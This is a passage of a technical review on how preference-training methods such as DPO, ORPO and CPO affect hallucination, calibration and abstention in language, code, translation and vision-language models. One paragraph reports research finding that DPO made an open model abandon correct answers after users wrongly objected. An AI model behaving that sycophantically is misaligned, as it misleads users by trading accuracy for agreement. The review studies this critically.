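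The result on QuALITY is weaker. Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of the questions correctly before preference training. Style-debiased DPO reached 59.2% at its best point, compared with 56.0% for ordinary DPO at the same learning rate and 57.3% for SamPO, a method that corrects only for length. Removing the style-only pairs instead of reversing them gave 56.1%, probably because the remaining pairs still differed in style. But over three runs, style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6% at its best point and 56.8% at the end of training, 0.6 points above the starting model.

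QuALITY and AToKE both ask about material from the training documents, so they reveal the shortcut but don't test transfer. The researchers also ran six general benchmarks, where average scores changed by about two points or less during the preference stage. Cancelling the style signal did not make the models more truthful on unrelated questions. One of the six benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests for common misconceptions, and accuracy on it fell by 2.0 to 2.6 points in all four experiments with the corrected method.

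The researchers left out ORPO and SimPO because neither uses a reference model. In this setting, the reference model protects knowledge that the trained model has just stored, so a poor result could have come from losing that protection rather than from the shape of the loss. Their exclusion leaves open whether the two methods are more or less prone to the style shortcut.

A study of sycophancy suggests that DPO can change a model's behaviour outside the training domain. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model drops a correct answer after the user wrongly objects to it. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32% in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, although the preference data contained no example of a model giving in. In half of the data, the chosen answers came from a larger model and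 the rejected answers from a smaller one, and the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained on that half alone, the rate was 35%, and when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%.

ORPO, SimPO, IPO and KTO all raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen answers raised it less than half as much as DPO, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered more than the chosen answers. ORPO's result is surprising because SFT usually makes up most of its loss.

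Accepting a user's false correction resembles accepting a false premise, and this result shows that a model can learn this kind of behaviour from data that contain no examples of it. That may not explain what happened to Llama 3, though. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote both biographies in each pair, so any hidden signal would have to lie in the difference between its more and less accurate answers.

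### PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on general preferences

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on the same general and safety preference data, instead of factuality pairs. The comparison shows how these objectives affect factuality when the training pairs weren't chosen to improve it.

The starting model was Llama 1 7B after SFT on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The tests measured factuality on held-out AlpacaFarm instructions, harder instructions based on AlpacaFarm prompts, AlpacaEval, and summaries of Reddit posts. For the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer was at least as factual as a reference answer. For the summaries, a separate classifier checked for unsupported claims. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed when the models chose words with little randomness.

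| Training | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaEval | Harder instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.1 | 62.0 | 75.8 | 83.0 |
| PPO | 76.2 | 58.9 | 74.5 | 83.2 |
| DPO | 77.9 | 63.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| ORPO | 80.3 | 64.2 | 77.1 | 82.9 |
| KTO | 78.3 | 65.8 | 83.9 | 82.9 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are the most factual methods outside the training domain. Their evidence comes mainly from the harder instructions, where both methods beat SFT by 7 to 8 points. ORPO scored best on AlpacaFarm but was only about a point above SFT on the harder instructions. On AlpacaEval, DPO and ORPO were within about two points of SFT, a difference that could be due to chance with 805 prompts.

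PPO's ranking is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists it at 65.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.2% on the harder instructions. Those figures would put it level with KTO instead of last.

The judge's factuality criterion also included completeness, which favours long answers. DPO and KTO gave much less concise answers than SFT, so part of their advantage may come from saying more. On the summaries, where the classifier checked only for unsupported claims, all five methods scored within half a point of each other. The judge's factuality ratings matched those of human annotators in 77.6% of cases. That is enough to detect large differences, but gaps of one or two points are hard to trust.

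Janiak and colleagues also report how much each method's score changes between AlpacaFarm and the other tests. For a second model, Qwen 2, factuality was 17 points lower on AlpacaEval than on AlpacaFarm with ORPO, 7 points lower with DPO and almost unchanged with KTO, but 13 points higher with SFT. A small drop does not show that a model is accurate, since a low score has less room to fall. Janiak and colleagues do not give the factuality scores themselves for Qwen 2.

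DPO's advantage over SFT may also depend on the model and the preference data. When Chaduvula and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train models on general preferences, most of the models hallucinated more.

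## Hallucinations that can be checked against the input

In some tasks, each input contains the evidence needed to check the output. A translation should match its source sentence, a line of code should fit the code around it, and a description should match the image. The model then doesn't have to assess whether it has learned the relevant facts. Rejecting hallucinations might work better in these tasks than on factual questions, where a preference pair about one person's career cannot teach a model the facts of another's. If training taught the model to stay close to the input, it would do so on new inputs too.

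### Translation

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, trained ALMA-7B-R, a translation model based on Llama 2. They built the preference pairs from its own output:

1. ALMA translated 2 to 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages: Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese.
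2. BLASER 2.0-QE, a model that compares the meaning of a translation with its source, rated each translation from 1 to 5. A translation rated 2.5 or lower counted as a hallucination and became a rejected response.
3. ALMA translated each of these source sentences 40 more times. A second similarity model picked the best version, which became the chosen response if BLASER rated it above 2.5.

This gave about 16,600 pairs. Hallucinations were rare, from 0.01% of sentences in German to 0.46% in Chinese, but most were extreme. For example, one English sentence said that five Indian states would vote on different days starting on 7 November. ALMA's German translation listed every date from the 7th to the 31st, and then repeated itself.

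Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations they checked and 87% of the German ones. Some of the rest were probably just loose translations. ALMA, for example, translated "she was backed into a corner" to say that she had manoeuvred herself into a predicament.

Tang and colleagues then trained ALMA with CPO, giving slightly more weight to pairs whose BLASER ratings differed more. On about 473,000 new sentences per language, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005%, a 96% reduction. Translation quality, measured by the learned score COMET, fell from 81.8 to 80.8. Mixing in ALMA's original preference pairs, which concern general quality, raised the COMET score to 81.6 without raising the hallucination rate.

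The improvement carried over to French, Italian and Spanish, in which ALMA had little or no training. The average hallucination rate in these languages fell by 89%, from 0.273% to 0.030%, and COMET scores barely changed. The improvement transferred much better than in the biography experiments, although the source sentences were still English news.

### Which part of CPO did the work?

Tang and colleagues also trained models with CPO's preference term alone and with its likelihood term alone. The table shows, for each language, the number of hallucinated translations among about 473,000 development sentences.

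| Target language | Before training | Preference term only | Likelihood term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

The paper describes the preference term alone as performing poorly because it raised the average hallucination rate to 3.556%. The whole increase came from Russian, where the model hallucinated on almost 18% of sentences. In the other four languages, the preference term alone removed about 91% of hallucinations. The likelihood term alone increased hallucination in three languages. Rejecting the hallucinations therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and the likelihood term prevented the collapse in Russian.

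Tang and colleagues may not have noticed the Russian failure during tuning. They chose the training settings mainly using sentences on which ALMA had already hallucinated, and only 186 of these were for Russian. A run could do well on those sentences and still make the model worse at translating ordinary ones.

### Did the model only learn to stop repeating itself?

In each language, between 58% and 86% of the hallucinations were loops that repeated the same words. The rejected translations averaged 844 characters and the chosen ones 168, so the model could have avoided most hallucinations just by learning when to stop.

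Hallucinations other than loops also became much rarer. About 600 of ALMA's 2,994 hallucinations on the test sentences were not loops, based on the published shares. After training on the mixed pairs, only 120 hallucinations of any kind remained, so those that weren't loops must have fallen by at least 80%. This figure is approximate because the test for loops looked for repeated four-word sequences and could miss, for instance, a single letter repeated hundreds of times.

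Tang and colleagues used BLASER both to select the training pairs and to measure the results, which may have exaggerated the gain. The repetition test, their second measure, showed a 92% reduction, but it only detects loops. When they lowered the threshold so that BLASER also flagged milder errors, the rate fell from 1.067% to 0.271%, a 75% reduction, so the method still helped with milder errors, but less than with extreme ones.

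### Filling gaps in code

Code-completion tools in editors often use small models, which see the code before and after a gap and fill it in. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a counter should first return 1, according to a comment in the code. The code adds 1 to the counter before returning it, so the counter has to start at 0. The original model started it at 1, although the surrounding code showed that this was wrong.

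The researchers took about 100,000 gaps from public code in eight programming languages. The developer's own code was the chosen response for each gap. Three OpenAI models wrote the rejected responses by inserting a plausible error: an invented method, a false parameter, an undefined variable or a made-up import. The researchers then trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder using SFT on the chosen responses alone, or DPO or ORPO on the pairs.

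The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps. The table shows the percentage of completions that exactly matched the developer's code, before and after the researchers cut each completion to the correct number of lines.

| Training | 3B, as written | 3B, cut | 7B, as written | 7B, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 52.0 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| SFT | 58.7 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| ORPO | 59.7 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
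| DPO | 13.3 | 16.9 | 24.2 | 25.8 |

ORPO beat SFT by a point or less, so the rejected completions added almost nothing, whereas they were essential in the translation result. One likely reason is that ORPO usually behaves much like SFT. Another is that ALMA's rejected translations were its own mistakes, while Qwen's rejected completions came from other models.

Erfanian and colleagues instead argue that SFT was enough because they had selected its examples for difficulty. But they selected for difficulty only in a separate experiment, where three other models judged whether each hallucinated completion was correct. With 5,000 examples each, SFT on gaps whose hallucinations few models judged correct gave 32.7% exact matches, and SFT on gaps whose hallucinations most models judged correct gave 37.7%. Rejected answers may thus help to select training examples even when the model never trains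 on them, but the evidence is weak because both scores were below the untrained model's 42.9%.

### Why DPO collapsed on code

Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to overlong output. SFT trains the model to end where the developer's code ends, whereas DPO only trains it to favour one completion over the other, which it can learn without learning to stop.

The 7B model did write too much after DPO. Cutting its completions raised their average similarity to the correct code from 0.36 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1. But exact matches rose by only 1.6 points, so most of the remaining text was still wrong, unless the excess was on the same line as the correct code, where the cut would miss it. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the collapse.

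Likelihood displacement could explain some of the rest, because it is worst when the two responses are similar, and the chosen and rejected completions often differed only in a single name. The rejected completions may also have been unlikely under Qwen, which would make the squeezing effect worse. ORPO's likelihood term protects against both problems. The comparison doesn't include DPO with an added SFT loss, which would show how much that term matters.

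DPO did better on three small Python tests, where the 3B model scored higher after DPO than after SFT. On the test with gaps of several lines, the model's score fell from 27.1% to 19.5% after DPO and to 11.0% after SFT. Erfanian and colleagues think SFT taught the smaller model to write short completions, because most of the training gaps were short.

Code, too, can only partly be checked against the input. The surrounding lines show whether a variable exists, but they may not show whether an outside package does, so the model has to recall that from memory.

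### Does preference training use the image?

In image description, unlike in the refusal experiments, the image contains the evidence needed to check a response, and the rejected response describes something that isn't in it. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that reported mustard on a hot dog covered in chili.

DPO can correct this mistake in two ways. The model might learn to check the image, or it might learn to mention mustard less often whenever it describes a hot dog. The second would make it miss mustard that is really there. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, separate the two by splitting the gap G between the chosen and rejected responses:

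G = (gap without the image) + (change in the gap when the image is added).

DPO's loss depends only on the total, so training can reduce it by changing the first part alone.

*mDPO* (2024) calls this problem *unconditional preference*. It trained Bunny, a 3B vision-language model, with DPO on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well or slightly better on MMHalBench, a hallucination test. This is direct evidence that DPO's benefit did not depend on the training images, although it covers one small model and one test.

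Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal states for 200 samples of original images and copies with important parts masked. The states for the two sets largely overlapped, both in the base model and after DPO. This is weaker evidence, because the sets can overlap even if each image's state differs consistently from that of its masked copy. To address the problem, they added a loss that makes the chosen description more likely with the original image than with the masked one.

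### Contextual preference gain

Ko and colleagues measured something slightly different. Their training prompts contained an image, a question and a correct caption, and they removed the caption while leaving the image in place. In the notation used for DPO, their contextual preference gain (CPG) is

CPG = β[(G − G₀ with the caption) − (G − G₀ without it)].

Ko and colleagues calculated CPG for Qwen2-VL 2B after training it with DPO, SimPO and RDPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length. The values clustered near zero in all three cases. Across several models, those with a higher CPG hallucinated less. The researchers conclude that ordinary preference training does not take context into account.

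This conclusion is too strong, because CPG measures a change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model scores the correct description higher by 1 without the caption and by 5 with it, and DPO raises these gaps to 4 and 8. CPG is then zero, although the caption still adds 4 to the gap. An untrained copy of the reference model would also have a CPG of zero, however much it relied on the caption. A value near zero therefore means training did not increase the model's use of the caption. The link between CPG and hallucination is also only a correlation, and stronger training could raise CPG and separately reduce hallucination.

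Their correction, C²-DPO, rewards a higher CPG directly:

loss = DPO loss with the caption − λ₁ · log σ(CPG) + λ₂ · DPO loss without the caption.

The last term stops the model from raising CPG simply by getting worse without the caption. The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination on two image-description tests.

| Model and training | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
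| LLaVA-1.5 7B, before training | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| DPO with captions | 5.9 | 14.9 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, before training | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 6.0 | 39.9 |
| DPO with captions | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| C²-DPO | 1.6 | 16.1 |

Ordinary DPO helped in three of the four comparisons, even without captions. Adding captions to the training prompts improved results much further, and C²-DPO improved on that by only about one percentage point. The 36% reduction reported in the abstract is the fall from 2.5% to 1.6%. The same correction lowered SimPO's rate on AMBER from 17.8% to 14.4%.

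In a further experiment, Ko and colleagues kept the caption and removed the image instead, so that the added loss rewarded the model for relying on the image. For Qwen2-VL, this matched the usual version on Object HalBench, but the hallucination rate on AMBER was 18.2%, slightly worse than DPO with captions. Rewarding reliance on the image therefore did not reliably reduce hallucination. Ko and colleagues suggest that removing the image takes away the main evidence for both responses, leaving a poor basis for comparing them.

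### Reasoning and final answers

Some vision-language models write out their reasoning before the answer, so a hallucination can start in either part. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied such models trained with OPA-DPO, which compares complete responses.

During training, the preference gap grew faster on the final answers than on the reasoning. The researchers then gave both responses in each pair the same reasoning, so that only the answers differed. Hallucination rates were about the same as with the full method, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the answers. The reasoning still contained more hallucinations than the answers did. Answers contained no hallucinations when the reasoning had none, partly because answers often repeat the reasoning.

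To correct this, Kong and colleagues propose RC-DPO, which adds a second comparison to make the correct answer more likely after good reasoning than after damaged reasoning. They find good reasoning by searching through the model's own attempts, and make the damaged version by deleting the 20% of words most closely tied to the image. The table shows the percentage of Object HalBench descriptions that mention an object missing from the image.

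| Training | R1-Onevision | MM-Eureka | ThinkLite-VL | OpenVLThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 34.0 | 30.7 | 31.7 |
| OPA-DPO | 40.0 | 29.0 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| RC-DPO | 21.7 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 24.3 |

RC-DPO did better on all four models, but it also used different training data. Removing the second comparison worsened results more than removing either the search or the deletion step, which suggests that the new loss matters too. Some of the improvement may come from answers that make fewer claims, as in the biography experiments. On AMBER, R1-Onevision's hallucination rate fell from 35.6% to 20.8%, while the share of real objects included in its answers fell from 63.7% to 59.5%.

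### Relevance to questions of memory

The translation result depended on the model already being able to produce an acceptable output, a condition that unknown questions do not meet. When Tang and colleagues resampled translations of the development sentences on which ALMA had hallucinated, they found an acceptable alternative 99.6% of the time. Nearly all of these sentences would therefore count as known under a lenient knowledge threshold, and CPO made ALMA more reliable at producing translations it could already produce. If none of a model's samples answers a question correctly, the chosen response has to be a refusal or come from somewhere else. In FLAME, chosen answers based on outside documents taught the model to invent facts.

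The 96% reduction is therefore better evidence for factuality pairs on half-known questions than for refusal pairs. It is also not evidence about discrimination, because none of the experiments on translation, code or image description used "I don't know" as a chosen response.

The failures are more likely to carry over, because they arise from the loss functions. Preference training without a likelihood term collapsed on Russian translation and on most of the code tests. DPO without an SFT loss had failed similarly in two of the refusal experiments.

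In the image experiments, preference training also reduced hallucination when it made little use of the evidence, which researchers could discover by removing the image. Removing a fact from a model's memory is harder, so when a model answers from memory, researchers may mistake a learned tendency to avoid certain topics or phrases for an ability to recognise what it doesn't know.

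## Confidence after preference training, and released models before and after it

A model can indicate that its answer may be wrong without refusing the question. It can state how confident it is, or researchers can estimate its confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Researchers can therefore also use confidence to test whether preference training teaches a model the limits of its knowledge.

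### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

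A model can also discriminate between its correct and wrong answers by being more confident in the correct ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives 60% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The second gives 99% on every correct answer and 90% on every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 0.37, but its AUROC is 1. A developer could set a threshold of 95% to make it refuse every question it would get wrong and no others. Discrimination therefore matters more for refusals, but the 90% figure would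 badly mislead a user who took it literally.

### Confidence after DPO and after SFT

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3 4B with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same 35,000 examples. They used seven tests, including reading comprehension, maths problems and trivia. On multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the model's answer as its confidence. On the others, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven tests, then results for TriviaQA without documents.

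| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 54.2% | 0.255 | 0.829 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 54.4% | 0.191 | 0.869 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 53.3% | 0.172 | 0.851 |

SFT did much better than DPO on both calibration and AUROC. DPO still improved calibration compared with the starting model, although the abstract states that it degraded the reliability of the model's confidence. Average AUROC did fall after DPO, almost entirely because of the maths problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. On TriviaQA, the test closest to the refusal experiments, AUROC rose slightly.

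Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error after DPO to higher accuracy. That cannot explain the lower error on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell by about a point. The training data also included examples in which the model judged its own answers, and these may have helped reduce the error.

After DPO, the model's confidence was close to either 0% or 100%. When the researchers sorted the TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence, the top five groups all had an average confidence of 100% after rounding, but their accuracy ranged from 62% to 90%. After SFT, average confidence rose gradually from 12% in the lowest group to 94% in the highest.

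A confidence threshold is more useful when a model's confidence varies gradually. In one test, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, but increased the SFT model's from 2% to 84%. A developer could therefore use the threshold to adjust the SFT model's caution far more easily than the starting model's. The researchers did not run this test on the DPO model.

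The experiment provides little evidence about rejecting hallucinations, because the rejected response to each trivia or maths question was an empty string. Only the pairs about the model's own answers had rejected responses that resembled hallucinations, which were wrong judgements of whether an answer was correct.

### What the losses predict

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss functions. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, whereas the DPO loss falls as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows.

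A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of similar questions apart. Answer A is the chosen response in 70% of their preference pairs and answer B in the other 30%. If *p* is the probability of A and B is the only alternative, the average SFT loss is

−0.7 · log p − 0.3 · log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. For DPO, let D be the increase in the log-probability gap between A and B, relative to the reference model. The average loss is

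−0.7 · log σ(βD) − 0.3 · log σ(−βD),

which is lowest when σ(βD) = 0.7, so D = 0.85/β. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that finds A and B equally likely, A ends up almost 5,000 times as likely as B. The same calculation for the other objectives, with one-token answers, gives the following.

| Objective | Settings | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.70 |
| DPO | β = 1 | 0.70 |
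| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.9998 |
| CPO | β = 0.1 | 0.72 |
| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.67 |
| ORPO | λ = 0.1 | 0.68 |

The likelihood terms in CPO and ORPO keep the probability close to 0.7. SimPO does so only for short answers, because it controls the average gap per token. If both answers had ten tokens, SimPO would make A more than 1,000 times as likely as B.

These are the end points of unlimited training, and real runs usually stop much earlier. Researchers seem to have published few, if any, measurements of calibration after CPO, SimPO or ORPO that could test the prediction. The Visual-Idk study measured the probability of a refusal after ORPO, not the model's confidence in its answers.

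### Confidence that the model states in words

A model can also state its confidence as part of its response, and preference training can directly affect what it states. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. On a common-sense test, models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while their SFT versions used more of the scale.

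To look for a cause, the researchers attached random confidence ratings to the responses in a set of preference pairs. Reward models tended to score a response higher when its confidence rating was high than when it was low, even if it was the rejected response. A DPO-trained model showed the same bias when the researchers used its probabilities as a reward. Ordinary preference training could therefore teach a model to sound confident whether or not it is right.

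Their remedy for DPO, called CDPO, adds pairs in which the response stays the same and only the rating changes. With R(y) = β · log(P(y)/P_ref(y)) and a constant *w*, the loss is

loss = DPO loss − w · [log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) + log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high))].

The model learns to give chosen responses a high confidence rating and rejected responses a low one. As with SEAL's special token, this lets the model signal low confidence without refusing to answer. Leng and colleagues tested this on a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO. As a control, they trained the same model further with ordinary DPO on the same responses. The table averages their results over six tests and two prompt styles.

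| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.369 | 0.560 | 58.5% |
| DPO | 0.362 | 0.558 | 59.8% |
| DPO, then more DPO | 0.283 | 0.575 | 61.1% |
| DPO, then CDPO | 0.224 | 0.633 | 60.8% |

The original DPO training barely changed calibration. ECE rose in six of twelve comparisons and fell in the other six. Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B, PPO lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons. On some tests, ECE probably fell because the model became more accurate while still giving high confidence ratings.

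CDPO raised AUROC in all twelve comparisons with the original DPO model, though an AUROC of 0.633 is still low. Further training with ordinary DPO accounts for over half of the fall in ECE but less than a quarter of the gain in AUROC, so the pairs about confidence seem to have improved discrimination. The rejected responses came from general preference data and were not always false, but this is still some of the better evidence that rejected answers can teach a model about its own errors if the training targets the confidence attached to those answers.

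For PPO, the same group either retrained the reward model on such pairs or adjusted the reward directly. The adjustment raises the reward for a confident response that scores above the recent average and lowers it for a confident response that scores below it. Both methods generally reduced calibration error without much loss of accuracy.

### Restoring calibration afterwards

If DPO mainly exaggerates differences in confidence, a simple correction after training should undo some of the damage. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, using four released models, three of them trained with DPO. They used multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

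They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a trained model favours the preferred response far more often than people do, as in the calculation above for DPO at a low β. This tendency carries over to choosing among options in an exam.

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one constant, which reduces its confidence without changing its answers. The main alternative was a short round of SFT on the correct options for 3,000 questions. The first three results columns show ECE on new questions from the same sources, and the last two show it on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions.

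| Model | After DPO | Temperature scaling | SFT | ARC, after DPO | ARC, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed between 40% and 60% of the error on the original sources, so much of the problem was general overconfidence. SFT removed more and raised accuracy on those sources by 2 to 4 points. The models stayed about as good at picking the preferred response in general preference data, so better calibration did not undo the earlier training.

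A stronger version of SFT also trained the models on the text of the questions and penalised poor calibration. It raised the Tülu model's accuracy from 62% to 83% on the original sources, but by only 2 points on ARC. A 21-point gain from 3,000 questions is surprising and might reflect overlap between the training and test questions.

The study is better evidence for the remedy than for the cause of poor calibration. Xiao and colleagues chose models that were already poorly calibrated and tracked ECE through the training stages of only one. They left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was reasonably well calibrated. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports notable overconfidence in four models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Neither study shows how common the problem is among released models.

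### Tülu 3 before and after DPO

Few developers release a model from each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI did so with Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024). After SFT, the institute trained the models with a form of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response's length, as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model. It then used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

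*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested these versions on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones include questions that rest on a false premise, have no known answer or lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. A model counts as abstaining if it declines to answer, expresses doubt or points out the problem. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

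The table combines these results with those from the factual tests in the Tülu 3 report. All figures are percentages, and the accuracy column shows accuracy on the answerable questions in AbstentionBench.

| Model and stage | PopQA | TruthfulQA | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base model | – | – | 42 | 44 |
| 8B, after SFT | 29.3 | 46.8 | 65 | 43 |
| 8B, after DPO | 29.3 | 56.1 | 74 | 53 |
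| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 55.0 | 75 | 51 |
| 70B, base model | – | – | 50 | 49 |
| 70B, after SFT | 48.6 | 55.7 | 70 | 57 |
| 70B, after DPO | 46.3 | 67.9 | 79 | 67 |
| 70B, after reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 67.6 | 79 | 66 |

DPO raised abstention by 10 points at both model sizes, and accuracy on answerable questions rose by 9 points, so the models do not seem to be simply refusing more. Kirichenko and colleagues found that most models rarely abstained when they should have answered, although Tülu's training increased unnecessary abstention on questions about recent events. Abstention on questions with missing context fell during training, with a sharp drop at the SFT stage.

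These observations are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because more than DPO changed between versions. The 8B model trained on about 271,000 preference pairs covering chat, mathematics, following exact instructions and other skills. Many responses came from other models, and no version received the same amount of additional SFT for comparison. The prompts listed for DPO also include about 11,000 from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with. AbstentionBench also includes questions from CoCoNot.

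To label preferences, GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the response with the highest average became the chosen one. A response rated 5, 5, 3 and 3 would therefore beat a more truthful one rated 3, 3, 4 and 5. Lambert and colleagues also chose the mix of pairs that gave the best average on a set of development tests that included PopQA and TruthfulQA. This choice may have favoured higher scores on both.

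Despite that selection, DPO did not improve accuracy on PopQA at either size. The accuracy of a 405B version also barely changed, from 55.7% before DPO to 55.4% after. Huang and colleagues similarly found that DPO hardly changed accuracy on short factual questions.

The gain of 9 to 12 points on TruthfulQA is harder to reconcile with earlier results. Ordinary DPO lowered the score in Chaduvula and colleagues' experiment, as did style-debiased DPO. Tülu's ratings for honesty and truthfulness may explain the difference. Part of the gain may also be a recovery of points lost during SFT, since Lambert and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores fell as they added more SFT data.

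The rise in abstention also contrasts with the trivia experiment of Cheng and colleagues, where DPO made an overcautious SFT model answer more. The two results are compatible if DPO's effect on abstention depends on the preference pairs and on how cautious the model was beforehand. But nobody could properly answer most of the questions in AbstentionBench, so it does not show whether Tülu became better at recognising gaps in its own knowledge. The 8B model's ECE of 0.195 on multiple-choice questions suggests that it remained overconfident.

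Reinforcement learning lowered abstention by only 1 or 2 points, but abstention fell much further in models trained to reason at length. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had an abstention recall of 46%, compared with 66% for the ordinary version. The reasoning often contained doubts about a question, but the final answer was definite. The lower recall is consistent with KARL's finding that rewarding only correct answers suppresses abstention, although this model learned from R1's outputs rather than directly from such rewards.

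### How Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training aimed specifically at unknown questions. Meta's stated principle was that this stage should teach the model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. As in the refusal experiments, the method sampled repeated answers to each question. Llama 3 wrote the questions from passages of its pre-training data, judged its answers against those passages, and wrote a refusal if the answers were consistently informative but wrong.

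The questions came from text the model had already seen, so a wrong answer meant it had failed to learn or recall the fact. It is unclear from the description whether the refusals were used as SFT targets, chosen responses in DPO, or both.

AbstentionBench gives a rough check on the result. At 8B, abstention recall was 44% for the base version of Llama 3.1, 66% for Meta's finished version, and 51% for the finished Tülu model built on the same base. At 70B, Meta's version had 64% and Tülu had 66%, so Meta's method had no consistent advantage on this test.

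Meta's 8B model also scored lower than Tülu on PopQA (20.2% against 29.1%). PopQA counts a refusal as an error, so a greater tendency to refuse could explain both differences. Formatting could equally explain the low PopQA score, since Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in their comparison came from models that did not follow the format of the example answers. Separate counts of refusals and wrong answers on PopQA would distinguish between these explanations.
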